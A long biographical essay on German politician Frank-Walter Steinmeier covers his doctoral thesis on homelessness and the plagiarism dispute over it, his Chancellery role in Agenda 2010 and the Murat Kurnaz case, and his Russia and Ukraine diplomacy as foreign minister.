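# Frank-Walter Steinmeier: a career from jurist and Chancellery chief to Federal President

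## Law in Giessen and work for Gerhard Schröder in Lower Saxony, 1976–1998

Frank-Walter Steinmeier (born 5 January 1956 in Detmold) is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) and has been Federal President, Germany's head of state, since March 2017. He trained as a lawyer and spent most of the 1990s as an official under Gerhard Schröder, then head of government in the northern state of Lower Saxony and later chancellor. The official curriculum vitae of the Bundespräsident, as Germans call their president, lists these offices:

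- 1991–1998: State Chancellery of Lower Saxony in Hanover, the office that runs the business of the state's head of government; its head from 1996
- 1998–2005: Federal Chancellery, the chancellor's office; its head from 1999
- 2005–2009: foreign minister, and from 2007 also deputy chancellor
- 2009–2013: chairman of the SPD group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament
- 2013–2017: foreign minister for the second time
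- since 2017: Federal President, with a second term from 2022

In 2009 he also ran for chancellor and lost.

Germany is a federation of sixteen states, each with its own parliament and government. In Lower Saxony, as in most states, the head of government is called the Minister-President. At the federal level, the Bundestag elects a chancellor, who governs, while the Federal President represents the country and has no executive tasks. Balthasar's biography *Steinmeier* (2017) describes the chancellor as probably the most powerful person in the country in practice, although the office ranks third in protocol, behind the Federal President and the president of the Bundestag. Every chancellor so far has come from one of two large parties, the centre-left SPD or the conservative CDU, which is allied with its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. Steinmeier was foreign minister in two governments that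 joined these two camps, an arrangement Germans call a grand coalition.

Steinmeier began studying law at Justus Liebig University in Giessen, Hesse, in 1976, after school and military service, and added political science in 1980. German lawyers take one state examination at the end of their studies and another after a period of practical training. The second qualifies them for the courts and the higher civil service. He passed the first in 1982, did his practical training in Frankfurt and Giessen, and passed the second in 1986. He then stayed at the university as a research fellow at the chair of public law and political science, and took his doctorate in law in 1991.

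### The thesis on homelessness

His doctoral thesis, *Bürger ohne Obdach* ("Homeless citizens"), deals with what the state owes to people who have nowhere to live. The full title mentions both a duty to provide housing and a right to a place to live, which differ greatly in law. When a landlord evicts a tenant who has nowhere to go, German authorities treat this as a danger to public safety, and police and public-order law, which covers averting such dangers, obliges the municipality to step in. But that duty lasts only as long as the danger does, and a bed in a hostel may be enough to end it. Someone with an individual right to housing could go to court to demand a proper dwelling.

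The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not explicitly grant such a right, as the Bundestag's research service points out. It protects both property and the inviolability of the home, but in an eviction the property is the landlord's. Welfare law does not fill the gap either. FU Berlin's *Obdachlos*, a model answer to an exercise for law students, takes the case of a man who wants the district office to put him back into the flat he used to rent. Welfare law allows an authority to help him find a flat, but not to interfere with the landlord's rights as a third party. It can therefore settle at most how to help him, while police and public-order law determines whether the authority must act at all. The statutes in the exercise are newer than the thesis, but Steinmeier was working on the same problem, which explains why a study of poverty had to deal so extensively with police law.

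He argued that because the authorities could always intervene this way at short notice, they had neglected prevention and lasting solutions. Long passages of the thesis, printed beside similar wording from other works in ProfNet's software report *Prüfbericht für Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier* (2017), show how he set up the inquiry. He wanted to find out whether officials' assumptions about homeless people, and about the effects of their own measures, would survive scholarly scrutiny. This led him to examine basic concepts of police law, above all the "disturber", the person whom the authorities hold answerable for a danger. He also planned to test what a "basic right to housing", which others were then demanding with some vehemence, would do for the homeless.

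Even the word "homeless" was hard to define. According to Steinmeier's thesis, courts in the early Federal Republic applied it only to people who had to spend day and night in the open, without even a makeshift shelter from the weather. In 1973 the state of Hesse adopted a much wider definition, which included people about to lose their homes and people already living in municipal shelters, but excluded vagrants who showed no sign of settling down. Steinmeier repeated an earlier author's pointed remark that under such a definition, most homeless people have a roof over their heads. Usage has since changed, and *Von der Notlösung zum Dauerzustand* ("From stopgap to permanent condition"), an analysis by Engelmann, Mahler and Follmar-Otto for the German Institute for Human Rights, counts as homeless both people on the street and those staying on a friend's sofa, in a car or in an emergency shelter.

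One remedy Steinmeier worked out in detail concerned empty flats. A federal statute prohibited owners in areas of shortage from using housing for other purposes without a permit, and the courts had come to apply this to demolition, deliberate neglect and vacancy. The statute provided only for fines, but Steinmeier argued that municipalities could still enforce the ban. Hamburg, Bremen and Berlin had passed their own laws to do so. Authorities elsewhere could use general police law, the same body of law he faulted in the treatment of homeless people, because a breach of the ban counted as a disturbance of public order. Census figures showed about 400,000 empty dwellings in western Germany, and he thought that bringing misused housing back to the market would ease the shortage without ending it.

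### The plagiarism allegation of 2013

Twenty-two years later, on 29 September 2013, the weekly magazine *Focus* reported that Uwe Kamenz, who taught business administration at a university of applied sciences in Dortmund, had found "extensive" evidence of plagiarism in the thesis. The report came as the SPD, which Steinmeier led in the Bundestag, was about to open talks on a grand coalition with Chancellor Angela Merkel. She had already lost two ministers, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg and Annette Schavan, over their doctoral theses. Steinmeier called the accusation "absurd", according to DW's *Steinmeier accused of plagiarism* (2013), and said he would view a review by the university "with great serenity", according to Fox News' *German opposition leader denies PhD plagiarism*. The following day he said he had asked Giessen to check the thesis for unacknowledged citations, according to The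 New York Times' *German Politician Faces Plagiarism Accusations* (2013).

The charge rested on software from ProfNet, an institute for internet marketing that Kamenz ran. The program compared the thesis word for word with texts it found through a search engine and with ProfNet's own collection, which included some 15,000 dissertations. It flagged any match of seven words or more. Kamenz (2013), in *Stellungnahme zur Kritik an dem ProfNet Prüfbericht 8048 (Steinmeier)*, a reply to his critics dated 19 October, reported 413 "indications" of plagiarism. Business Recorder reported 500 suspicious similarities with about 100 sources, and Klaue (2013), in *Arm, aber redlich*, a scornful comment piece in the weekly *Jungle World*, cited an "overall plagiarism probability" of 63 per cent.

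Seven words is a low threshold for a match. One match was the phrase "to put it with Ernst Bloch", which the program had also found in a 1982 government declaration by Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Kamenz conceded that this was a stock phrase and not plagiarism, but said that the program would have given it a weight of 1 per cent at most. The political scientist Stephan Leibfried counted 163 suspicious passages in the main text and found that about 50 were quotations from statutes. He concluded that eight could, with some effort, be called plagiarism. Kamenz objected that Leibfried had not identified those eight.

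They also disagreed over Steinmeier's use of his own earlier work. He had published some of the material in the law journal *Kritische Justiz* in 1989, and Leibfried saw nothing wrong with an author drawing on his own article. Kamenz answered that an examiner is entitled to expect new wording, and that the article had a second author, Albrecht Brühl, so part of what Steinmeier reused might not have been his. The second objection has some force, but on one of the pages where ProfNet marks such a match, Steinmeier's footnote cites the joint article.

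Kamenz overreached on intent. He insisted that his report listed only indications and never asserted that anyone had copied. Yet in the same reply he wrote that Steinmeier had "forgotten" the quotation marks more than 400 times, and took this as proof that Steinmeier had acted knowingly. That figure can only come from the full list of matches, including those Kamenz had just admitted were harmless.

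Some of the matches were real, though. On the first page of the thesis, a passage about the housing shortage of 1950, when more than 16 million households shared fewer than 11 million dwellings, follows a 1988 essay almost word for word. A footnote cites the essay, but no quotation marks show how much of the wording comes from it. Ten pages on, a sentence criticising the federal government's complacency about housing closely matches a 1987 article in a journal of tenancy law, but the footnote within that sentence cites a government answer in parliament instead. An examiner would want to know about both. Neither shows whether the author meant to deceive, and the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, another critic of the report, had said at the outset that the machine can only give hints and a person has to decide.

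On 5 November 2013, a university committee found "technical weaknesses" in the citations but no "fraudulent intent or academic misconduct", and ruled that Giessen should not withdraw the doctorate, according to DW's *Steinmeier cleared of plagiarism* (2013). "Technical weaknesses" is a fair description of citing a source in a footnote but omitting the quotation marks. A finding against a senior politician was possible, since the University of Düsseldorf had stripped Schavan of her doctorate that same year, while she was the minister responsible for education.

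ProfNet ran the thesis through its program again in January 2017, shortly before Steinmeier's election as president. The "overall plagiarism probability" now came to 99 per cent, and the various kinds of indication total 1,376, including 485 citation errors and 221 cases of reuse of his own work. The program and its stock of comparison texts had changed since the 2013 analysis of the same thesis, and according to a note in the report, all its results depend on the state of the software. It is therefore unclear what the probability measures.

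### Hanover

In 1991, the year of his doctorate, Steinmeier left the university for the State Chancellery in Hanover, where Schröder had been Minister-President since the previous year. He started as desk officer for media law and policy, a post that involved drafting papers on the subject and following it through the ministries. Media law is a substantial subject for a German state because the states, not the federation, make broadcasting law, and they have to agree common rules by treaty. The sixteen states signed such a treaty for the newly united country in August 1991.

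Two years later, in 1993, he became head of Schröder's office. The holder of this job organises the Minister-President's working day, prepares him for meetings and has a good deal of say over which papers and people reach him. It began the close work with Schröder that later took Steinmeier into federal politics.

In 1994 Steinmeier took over the department for policy guidelines, interministerial coordination and planning. The guidelines are the general policy that a Minister-President sets and ministers must follow in running their departments. Coordination involves noticing when a ministry's draft departs from that policy or conflicts with another ministry's draft, and resolving the problem, preferably before it reaches the cabinet. Steinmeier's thesis had described how, without such coordination, one authority can pass homeless people on to another's budget.

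At the end of October 1996 he became State Secretary, the highest rank below a minister, and head of the State Chancellery. He now ran the whole office, including the preparation of cabinet meetings and dealings with all the ministries. He had risen from desk officer to head of the office in five years. Every step had been by appointment, and he would not sit in a parliament until 2009. His standing therefore depended on how well he served Schröder. When Schröder won the federal election of 1998 and became chancellor, Steinmeier went with him to the Federal Chancellery.

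## Head of the Federal Chancellery: Agenda 2010 and the Kurnaz case, 1998–2005

Steinmeier joined the Federal Chancellery, then still in Bonn, in autumn 1998 as State Secretary and commissioner for the intelligence services. Bodo Hombach, a minister, ran the office until he left for a European post in the summer of 1999. Steinmeier succeeded him and kept both the intelligence brief and the rank of State Secretary. Everyone else who has headed the Chancellery since 1984 has been a federal minister, so Steinmeier was unusual in preparing the decisions of a cabinet he did not belong to.

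The work resembled the coordination he had done in Hanover, on a larger scale. Shortly before cabinet meetings, the head of the Chancellery meets the ministries' State Secretaries to try to settle their remaining disputes. If he fails, the chancellor has to step in. Little of this happens in public, and Steinmeier's nickname was "the grey efficiency", a pun on "grey eminence".

His authority over the intelligence services was uneven. The foreign service, the BND, answers directly to the Chancellery. The domestic service, the BfV, and the Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, belong to the Interior Ministry, so he could only coordinate their work with that of the other agencies. He did this at the "presidents' round", a regular Chancellery meeting of the agency heads and State Secretaries from the ministries concerned.

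### Agenda 2010

Schröder narrowly won a second term in September 2002, when the economy had almost stopped growing and more than four million people were out of work. Germany pays for pensions, health care and unemployment benefit largely through contributions on wages. Rising unemployment therefore cut the insurance funds' income and raised their spending, while higher contribution rates made workers more expensive to employ.

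Some of the proposed remedies were already on paper. In February 2002 the government had appointed a fifteen-member commission under Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's personnel director, which drew up thirteen sets of changes to the labour market. In December a Chancellery planning paper that argued for lowering labour costs by reforming social insurance reached the press. The paper is good evidence that much of the agenda took shape in the office Steinmeier ran. Schröder presented the programme to the Bundestag on 14 March 2003. Its name refers to the deadline of the EU's Lisbon Strategy, a plan to make Europe more competitive by 2010.

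Older workers had been able to draw earnings-related unemployment benefit for up to 32 months. Agenda 2010 cut this to 18 months for those aged 55 and over and 12 months for everyone else. It also relaxed dismissal protection, which had applied to firms with more than five employees and now applied to new staff only in firms with more than ten. The government also cut income taxes and reduced what patients and pensioners received.

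The most far-reaching measure, Hartz IV, took effect on 1 January 2005. Until then, people whose unemployment benefit ran out moved to unemployment assistance, which was lower but still tied to their former wage, with no time limit. Hartz IV merged this assistance with social assistance, the means-tested minimum for the poor. Both groups now received a flat rate of €345 a month in western Germany or €331 in the east, plus rent and heating. A fifty-year-old fitter who had paid contributions for thirty years could therefore receive the same payment after twelve months without work as someone who had never had a job.

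Schröder's coalition with the Greens had a majority of only a few seats, and the unions and the left of the SPD objected. He tied his own future to the programme, and a special party conference backed him in June 2003. Parts of the package also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, where the CDU and its allies held a majority. Government and opposition reached a compromise in December that included the threshold of ten employees.

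Steinmeier ran the planning for Agenda 2010, coordinated the ministries that wrote the laws and helped hold the coalition's majority together, though he had no vote in the Bundestag and did not lead the SPD. The Hartz commission supplied much of the agenda's labour-market content, and Schröder decided to stake the government on the package. Accounts of Steinmeier's career often call him a principal architect of the agenda, which is fair as a description of his role in putting it together.

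Unemployment initially rose after the reforms, passing 5.2 million in February 2005, partly because the merger brought many former recipients of social assistance into the count. It was down to 3.8 million by May 2007, and the unemployment rate fell from about 10 per cent in the mid-2000s to around 7 per cent by 2011.

Defenders credit the agenda with this recovery, but economists who have studied its effect disagree widely. Tom Krebs and Martin Scheffel simulated Hartz IV in 2013 and found that it lowered the long-run unemployment rate by 1.4 percentage points, which would account for less than half of the fall. Andrey Launov and Klaus Wälde put the effect at roughly 0.1 points the same year. Christian Dustmann and three other economists argued in 2014 that the recovery owed more to unions and employers, who had begun in the 1990s to let individual firms depart from industry-wide wage agreements.

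The evidence on poverty is also hard to interpret. About 11 per cent of Germans lived below the poverty line in 2001, 12.3 per cent in 2004 and about 14 per cent in 2007, but these figures come from different statistics, and part of the increase predates Hartz IV. Low pay had also begun to spread in the 1990s, and by 2010 Eurostat classed 22 per cent of German employees as low-wage earners, on two thirds of the median hourly wage or less. The critics have a better case against the reform on low pay, because it obliged the long-term unemployed to accept almost any legal job, and Germany had no general minimum wage until 2015. Late in 2006 a study for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the SPD, classed 4 per cent of people in the west and 20 per cent in the east as living in precarious conditions.

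The SPD lost votes because of Agenda 2010. It won only 21 per cent in the European election of June 2004. That August, demonstrations against Hartz IV grew within two weeks from about 10,000 people to more than 100,000, mostly in the east. After the party lost its heartland of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2005, Schröder deliberately lost a confidence vote to trigger an early federal election, which ended his chancellorship. A somewhat more generous benefit replaced Hartz IV in 2023, and that benefit ended in July 2026.

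### Murat Kurnaz

Murat Kurnaz was born in Bremen in 1982 and grew up there, but he was a Turkish citizen and lived in Germany on a permanent residence permit. On 3 October 2001, aged nineteen, he flew to Pakistan, where he says he hoped to study at a religious centre. Late that year, Pakistani police took him off a bus and handed him over to American forces. They held him at Kandahar in Afghanistan and then, from early 2002, at Guantánamo Bay. Kurnaz says they tortured him.

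The police in Bremen suspected that Kurnaz had gone to fight for the Taliban. *Deutschlands Rolle im Krieg der USA gegen den Terror* ("Germany's role in the US war on terror"), the dissent to the later inquiry by the Left Party's parliamentary group (Fraktion DIE LINKE), gives the most detailed account of their evidence. The group opposed the government and the text is partisan, but it cites files and testimony throughout. The brother of a friend had reportedly told a border officer that the friend was following Kurnaz to Afghanistan to fight the Americans. Kurnaz had also bought field trousers, hiking boots and binoculars. The brother denied the remark within days, and Kurnaz had left four days before the war in Afghanistan began. The federal prosecutor, asked in January 2002 to take over the case, did not see even an initial suspicion.

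That same month Kurnaz's mother wrote to the foreign minister, Joschka Fischer of the Greens. Fischer later said that he had tried to get Kurnaz released in 2002 and that the US government had blocked him (UPI, 2007). Meanwhile, the Chancellery was treating the case as an intelligence matter. On 9 July 2002 the presidents' round decided to have Kurnaz questioned at Guantánamo. It kept the BKA out because the prisoners there had no clear legal status. Hansjörg Geiger, then State Secretary in the Justice Ministry, told the inquiry that the inhumane treatment of prisoners was known at the time, but the individual methods of torture were not.

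Officers of the BND and the BfV questioned Kurnaz in September. They concluded that he had ended up in his situation through naivety or immaturity, or had simply been in the wrong place at the wrong time. They found that he knew nothing about al-Qaeda and threatened neither German nor American security. At the beginning of October, the BfV officer told colleagues to expect the Americans to free Kurnaz soon, after which he could travel to Germany.

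The presidents' round discussed Kurnaz on 8 and 29 October. August Hanning, the head of the BND, told the inquiry that he had offered no assessment at those meetings. The heads of the other federal agencies testified that they had called Kurnaz a potential danger. The round agreed that he should go to Turkey if he was released. According to an Interior Ministry memo of 30 October, the ministry and the Chancellery agreed that his return to Germany was "not wanted".

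The memo also set out how to prevent it. Under the law on foreigners, a residence permit lapsed after more than six months abroad, and the ministry held that this applied even if the absence was involuntary. Another passage from the files, which the *Berliner Zeitung* published in 2007, explains why officials took this approach. According to DW's *What Did He Know?* (2007), they feared that the "thin evidence" of terrorism would lead to a long court battle while Kurnaz was living in Germany. As late as 6 November, the BND, which reported to Steinmeier, told the Bremen police in writing that Kurnaz posed no threat. The government had acted on the opposite assessment a week earlier.

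### The disputed offer and the release

The most contested point in the case is whether the United States had offered to release Kurnaz. Geiger remembered hearing in the presidents' round that the Americans might hand Kurnaz over if Germany watched him around the clock and placed him as an informant among Islamists, but he could no longer say how serious this "offer" had been. Ernst Uhrlau, another witness, had spoken of an offer to the weekly *Die Zeit* in 2006, but told the committee that it had not been realistic. Hanning had the impression that the Americans were ready to release Kurnaz, but could not say exactly why. Fraktion DIE LINKE concedes that the committee found no solid evidence of a formal, binding offer, but argues that there was a realistic prospect of release.

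The SPD would not accept even that. *Unterrichtung über den Abschluss des Ersten Untersuchungsausschusses* (Hartmann, 2009), a letter to the party's members of parliament, dismissed the idea that there had been any chance of an early release as a disproved fairy tale. Michael Hartmann was the SPD's lead member on the committee and wrote to prepare colleagues for an election campaign. His denial is hard to reconcile with the meetings of October 2002. Senior officials had little reason to agree on where a prisoner should go, and to inform the Americans, unless they thought his release was possible.

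It is unclear whether Kurnaz would have been freed if Germany had agreed to take him back. On 17 December 2002, weeks after the decision against his return, the BfV still reported that his release was imminent and that, according to the Americans, nobody could now prevent it. Yet he remained at Guantánamo for more than three and a half years. US officials may have changed their minds for other reasons, or Germany's refusal may have counted against him.

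The Interior Ministry kept trying to bar Kurnaz. In 2004 it had him put on the border police's watch list and arranged an entry ban until May 2007 for the whole Schengen area, the European countries without internal border checks. When the Bremen authorities asked in September 2005 what it knew about him apart from his detention, the ministry answered that the circumstances of his arrest were enough to justify suspicion. The Left Party's dissent rightly objects that this reasoning was circular. On 30 November 2005 an administrative court in Bremen ruled that his residence permit had never lapsed, because his imprisonment had kept him from applying to extend it.

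Angela Merkel had become chancellor eight days earlier, with Steinmeier as her foreign minister. She raised the case with President George W. Bush, and the Americans released Kurnaz without charge in August 2006. He returned to Bremen.

### The parliamentary inquiry

The Bundestag had already set up a committee of inquiry into the Schröder government's part in the American "war on terror". On 29 March 2007 Steinmeier told the committee that he still thought keeping Kurnaz out had been "correct", according to DW's *Steinmeier on the Defense* (2007). He said that in October 2002 warnings of attacks were arriving every week, and the authorities believed there were about 3,000 "sleepers", extremists who lived inconspicuously until called upon. Senior intelligence officers had described Kurnaz as a security risk, he said, and he had seen no reason to doubt them. He also said that the government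 had intervened many times to have Kurnaz sent to Turkey, but that the US had "never considered releasing him".

Otto Schily, the former interior minister, took political responsibility on the same day and said that Steinmeier had had to rely on the analysis of the ministry and the services. According to Duitsland Instituut's *Schily verdedigt Steinmeier in zaak-Kurnaz* (2007), Schily pointed out that he had not attended the meeting of 29 October. DW's *Did Germany Do Enough?* (2007) reported that Hanning had defended the decision three weeks earlier. He told the committee that his own officers' report from Guantánamo was grossly flawed. In *German Guantanamo Case*, a comment for DW, Fürstenau (2007) found Steinmeier's account of his dilemma credible but thought many questions remained open.

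A coordinator cannot redo every agency's analysis, and ignoring warnings would still have been unwise thirteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the agencies did not agree about Kurnaz. The officers who had met him thought he was harmless, and Steinmeier was the person best placed to ask why their superiors disagreed. His statement that the US never considered releasing Kurnaz also goes further than Hanning's testimony supports.

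The government withheld its papers on the October 2002 meetings from the committee, so exactly what Steinmeier heard there remains unclear. In summer 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had interpreted its right to secrecy too broadly. The committee had already delivered its final report, and Jungle World judged that the ruling would probably come too late for the committee.

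The committee heard 140 witnesses and published its report in June 2009, three months before the election in which Steinmeier stood for chancellor. The CDU and the SPD, by then in coalition, concluded that neither he nor the Schröder government was to blame, because Kurnaz was not a German citizen and it had been difficult to establish how dangerous he was. The opposition parties accused the government of prolonging his suffering, and the Green member Hans-Christian Ströbele held Steinmeier responsible for a failure to render assistance, according to DW's *Iraq war fallout* (2009). According to the same article, the opposition also said that American officials had formally asked Germany to take Kurnaz back, a stronger claim than the Left Party's own dissent supports. The majority's point about citizenship has some force, since Germany had no legal duty to give him consular help, but it does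 less to justify taking away his right to come home.

### German agents and the Iraq war

Schröder publicly opposed the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 and kept German soldiers out of the fighting, but told the Bundestag that Germany would honour its commitments to its allies. During the invasion, two BND officers worked in Baghdad. Steinmeier approved posting another German intelligence officer to the headquarters of the American commander, General Tommy Franks, in Qatar, and this officer passed on the Baghdad officers' information. Franks told *Der Spiegel* in December 2008 that the men in Baghdad had been "invaluable".

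CDU members of the committee, the Greens and the liberal FDP called this indirect participation in the war. The SPD replied that the reports were meant to protect civilian sites, and Hartmann insisted that no bomb had fallen because of them. He wrote that the two officers' main task had been to give the German government its own picture of events. Fraktion DIE LINKE objected that information about sites to be spared had played only a minor part, and that the BND had also reported potential targets.

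Hartmann's defence addresses only whether any particular report led to a particular strike. Intelligence can help a military campaign without leading to a specific strike, and Franks evidently thought the German intelligence had helped. The CDU also had a stake in the dispute, as some of its politicians had openly favoured German involvement in 2003 and the party was running against Steinmeier in 2009. Hartmann conceded that the government should have informed the Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel earlier and more fully in some of the cases under investigation. The coalition and the FDP agreed to strengthen the panel's powers.

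## Foreign minister and candidate for chancellor, 2005–2017

The early election that Schröder had forced took place in September 2005. The CDU/CSU won 35.2 per cent of the vote and the SPD 34.2 per cent. Neither could form a majority with the small party it preferred, so they governed together under Merkel. The SPD received eight ministries and gave the Foreign Office to Steinmeier. Few voters knew him, but foreign governments had dealt with him for years at the Chancellery. When Franz Müntefering left the cabinet in November 2007, Steinmeier also became vice-chancellor.

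Steinmeier and Merkel agreed on most foreign policy, including pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme. He favoured Turkish entry into the European Union, which she opposed. Their longest-running difference was over Russia. She put more weight on human rights, while he put more on trade and on bringing Russia into joint institutions.

### The 2009 candidacy and the years in opposition

By 2008 the SPD was far behind in the polls and its chairman, Kurt Beck, was unpopular. Beck had decided to propose Steinmeier as candidate for chancellor, but press reports just before the announcement made it look as if others had forced the choice on him. Beck resigned on 7 September at a meeting of party leaders near Potsdam. The leadership chose Steinmeier as candidate the same day and made him acting chairman until Müntefering took over in October.

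Steinmeier campaigned for a general minimum wage, a higher top rate of income tax, tax rules to deter very high executive pay and bonuses, and better public health care. In August 2009 he added a "Germany Plan" for four million new jobs by 2020, many of them in environmental technology and health care. Germany was then in its deepest recession since the Second World War, and many commentators did not take the jobs target seriously.

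On 27 September 2009 the SPD won 23.0 per cent of the vote, 11.2 points less than in 2005 and its worst result in a federal election until then. It lost about six million votes. Merkel formed a new government with the FDP.

Agenda 2010 hurt the campaign, especially because the Left Party now competed for the voters the reforms had angered. But it cannot explain the whole fall, since the SPD had won 34.2 per cent in 2005, when Hartz IV was only months old. Much of the damage must have come during the four years in coalition with Merkel. The SPD had campaigned in 2005 against her plan to raise value-added tax by two points, then agreed in the coalition to raise it by three. It also supported gradually raising the pension age to 67.

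Steinmeier found it hard to attack the chancellor while serving as her deputy in the coalition, and their only television debate was notably polite. He also had no plausible route to the chancellery, because the SPD had ruled out governing with the Left Party and the FDP had ruled out a coalition with the SPD and the Greens. According to election-night estimates, about two million former SPD voters stayed at home, nearly twice as many as switched to the Left Party. This suggests that many of them saw little reason to vote, rather than preferring another party.

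Steinmeier won a seat in Brandenburg and became chairman of the SPD parliamentary group, which made him leader of the opposition. The euro crisis dominated these years. In December 2010 he and Peer Steinbrück, a former finance minister, wrote in the *Financial Times* proposing losses for holders of Greek and similar debt, guarantees for stable countries, and a limited issue of joint eurozone bonds. Steinmeier accused Merkel of doing too little, too late, but his group mostly voted for her rescue packages for Greece. He withdrew from the contest to challenge her again in 2013. Steinbrück ran instead, and the SPD won 25.7 per cent of the vote. Another grand coalition followed, and Steinmeier returned to the Foreign Office that December.

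### Closer ties as a policy towards Russia

The Russia policy that later did most harm to Steinmeier's reputation dates from his first term as foreign minister. In an October 2006 interview, a radio journalist told him that the SPD expected him to continue Schröder's policy towards the east (German Federal Foreign Office, *Securing the energy supply*, 2006). His planning staff had just drafted a strategy titled "rapprochement through interlinking". The title echoes "change through rapprochement", the phrase with which Egon Bahr, an adviser to Willy Brandt, prepared West Germany's opening to the Soviet bloc in the 1960s. Steinmeier openly claimed this tradition in a March 2008 speech (German Federal Foreign Office, 2008). He granted that there was ample reason to criticise Russia's domestic policies, but thought that focusing only on them would waste opportunities.

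The Berlin think tank SWP (2006), which advises the government and parliament, noted that Russia was not a democracy but called the basic idea of Steinmeier's strategy right. It objected only to the plan for a comprehensive new agreement between the EU and Russia, which would revive arguments about values. The security analyst Frank Umbach had warned in February 2006 that Germany was becoming too dependent on Russian energy. Steinmeier replied in March 2007 with an article in *Internationale Politik*, "Interlinking and Integration". He argued that the EU had made peace among its members by tying their interests together, and that similar ties could draw Russia closer. Lasting security in Europe, he wrote, was possible only with Russia, "not without it or even against it".

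He gave the fullest version of the argument in *Time for a German-Russian Modernization Partnership* (2008), a speech to students in Yekaterinburg six days after Dmitry Medvedev became Russia's president. A country's influence, he said, now depended more on knowledge and the ability to change than on its territory or the number of its tanks and missiles. Russia therefore had to broaden its raw-materials economy, which the state could not do without entrepreneurs, a lively civil society and foreign capital. Investors would come only if they could rely on independent courts and predictable procedures. A government that wanted growth would thus have its own reasons to strengthen the rule of law.

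Steinmeier offered Russia practical German help, including further training for judges and lawyers, a joint master's course in public administration, vocational training and cooperation in medicine. He put the most emphasis on energy efficiency. Russia lost about 40 per cent of the energy it produced before it reached consumers. Better equipment would leave Russia more energy to use or export, bring orders to German firms and make Germany's own supply more secure.

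Gas was the weak point of the modernisation partnership, because the Russian state could earn large revenues from it without independent courts or a lively civil society. The fastest-growing trade therefore put little pressure on Moscow to reform. Steinmeier also treated dependence as mutual, but a government willing to accept the losses could use it as a threat. Russia supplied about 40 per cent of Germany's gas at the time and about 55 per cent before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia fought a war with Georgia three months after the speech in Yekaterinburg, but the EU still adopted its own modernisation partnership with Russia in 2010.

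### Kyiv and Minsk

When Steinmeier returned to office in December 2013, protesters were occupying the centre of Kyiv. President Viktor Yanukovych had refused to sign an association agreement with the EU, and in his inaugural speech Steinmeier criticised Russia for exploiting Ukraine's economic distress to block the agreement. On 20 February 2014 police shot dozens of protesters. Steinmeier flew to Kyiv that day with his Polish and French colleagues, Radosław Sikorski and Laurent Fabius, and negotiated through the night with Yanukovych and the opposition.

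Under the agreement of 21 February, Ukraine would restore its 2004 constitution within 48 hours, form a national unity government within ten days and elect a new president by December. Steinmeier, Sikorski and a French official acting for Fabius signed as witnesses, but the Russian envoy did not. Many protesters refused to let Yanukovych stay in office for another ten months, the police withdrew from the government quarter, and he left Kyiv the same evening. Parliament removed him the next day. The agreement had helped to stop the killing, but Russia cited its collapse as proof of a coup and annexed Crimea in March.

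Fighting then broke out in the Donbas, the industrial region in eastern Ukraine, where Russia armed separatists and later sent its own troops. In June 2014 the leaders of Germany, France, Russia and Ukraine met in Normandy during the D-Day commemorations, and talks among the four countries became known as the "Normandy format". Steinmeier hosted several rounds in Berlin for the foreign ministers. A ceasefire signed in Minsk in September 2014 did not last. In February 2015, with Ukrainian troops close to defeat at the town of Debaltseve, the four leaders negotiated a second Minsk agreement.

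Both sides promised to stop fighting and pull back heavy weapons. Foreign forces were to leave, Ukraine was to grant the separatist areas an amnesty and a special status, and the areas were to hold local elections under Ukrainian law. The main obstacle to carrying out the agreement became the order of these steps, under which Ukraine would start to regain control of its border with Russia on the day after the elections and would have full control only after a constitutional reform.

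### The Steinmeier formula

The Ukrainian parliament did not want to grant special status before it knew who would govern the areas, and the separatists did not want to hold elections before they had the status. In autumn 2015 Steinmeier proposed that both should happen at the same moment:

1. The areas vote under Ukrainian law, with observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which Russia, Ukraine and most Western countries belong.
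2. When the polls close at 8 p.m., the law on special status comes into force provisionally.
3. The OSCE's election office reports on whether the vote met its standards and Ukrainian law.
4. If it did, the special status becomes permanent.

The status would give the areas their own police, a say in appointing judges and prosecutors, and the right to cooperate with neighbouring Russian regions. The formula specified when the status would begin, but not when Russian forces would leave or who would guard the border on election day.

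Kyiv wanted troops out and the border under its control before any vote. Otherwise candidates loyal to Ukraine would have to campaign among armed men, most of the people who had fled would be unable to take part safely, and Russia could send in reinforcements at any time. A favourable report would then give Russia's allies a permanent legal place inside the Ukrainian state. Moscow pointed to the agreement, which put the border last. It argued that once Ukraine had closed the border, it could retake the areas by force and abandon the special status. President Vladimir Putin said in December 2019 that this would lead to a massacre like that of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995.

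Ukraine accepted the formula in writing on 1 October 2019, under its new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Thousands of people in Kyiv protested against "capitulation", although Zelensky promised to hold no elections while Russian troops were in the separatist areas. Most of the concession they feared was already in the Minsk agreement, and Steinmeier's proposal added only the timing and the OSCE's verdict. The formula could work only if both governments wanted the areas back inside Ukraine on terms the other could accept, and they did not. The elections never took place. In February 2022 Putin recognised the two separatist "republics" as states and declared that the Minsk agreements no longer existed.

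### From sabre-rattling to the admission of 2022

In June 2016, during a large military exercise in Poland, Steinmeier warned NATO against inflaming the situation with "loud sabre-rattling and warmongering". Russian media welcomed the remark and CDU politicians attacked it. The countries on NATO's eastern border, which had asked for protection after Russia annexed Crimea, heard a German minister describe that protection as a provocation. His government acted more firmly, backing the EU's sanctions and soon taking command of a new NATO battalion in Lithuania.

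Oleg Orlov, head of the Russian human rights organisation Memorial, said in 2009 that Steinmeier had prolonged Schröder's policy and that it was bad for civil society and democracy in Russia. The journalists Reinhard Bingener and Markus Wehner, who later wrote a book about Schröder's network, count Steinmeier as part of it and argue that he drew no conclusions from the annexation of Crimea.

That overstates what he said. In *Germans and Russians* (2014), another speech in Yekaterinburg, he told a Russian audience that the annexation was the low point of Europe's worst foreign policy crisis since the Cold War. He also defended himself against the charge of naivety. A future without conflict was unrealistic, he said, but wars in Syria and the spread of nuclear weapons concerned both sides, and neither could deal with them alone. He asked whether his 2008 assumption about tanks and knowledge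 had been false and answered, "I don't think so." He even suggested talks between the EU and the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's trade bloc. In August 2016 he recalled the "great optimism" behind the partnership (German Federal Foreign Office, 2016).

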